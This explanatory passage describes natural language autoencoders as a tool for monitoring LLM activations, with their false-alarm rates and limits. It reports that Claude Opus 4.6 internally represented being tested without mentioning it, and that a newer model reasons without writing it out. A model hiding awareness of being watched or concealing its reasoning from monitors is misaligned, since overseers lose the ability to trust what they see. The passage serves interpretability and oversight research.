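Natural language autoencoders need no prepared questions. As Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, one model turns a hidden state $h$ into a description, and a second model tries to rebuild the hidden state from the description alone. Training brings the rebuilt vector $\hat h$ close to the original by reducing an error such as

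$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2.$$

This goal does not explicitly reward accurate descriptions, and a partly false one may still help the second model. Nevertheless, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training in three Claude models, and they checked their main findings with other methods. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions showed cases in which the model represented that it was being tested but its output did not mention this.

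*AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of May and June* (2026), a research digest, reports that the descriptions indicated awareness of being tested in more than 5% of cases on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested. The rate was 4% in ordinary use, where there was no test to notice. A search tool with the same false alarm rate would flag 39,600 of the 990,000 harmless documents in the running example. Even if it also flagged all 10,000 harmful ones, its precision would be about 20%.

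According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Anthropic now uses tools of this kind in monitoring its own models but does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Its interpretability team is still investing in them because the main alternative, reading what a model writes, may be getting less effective. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.
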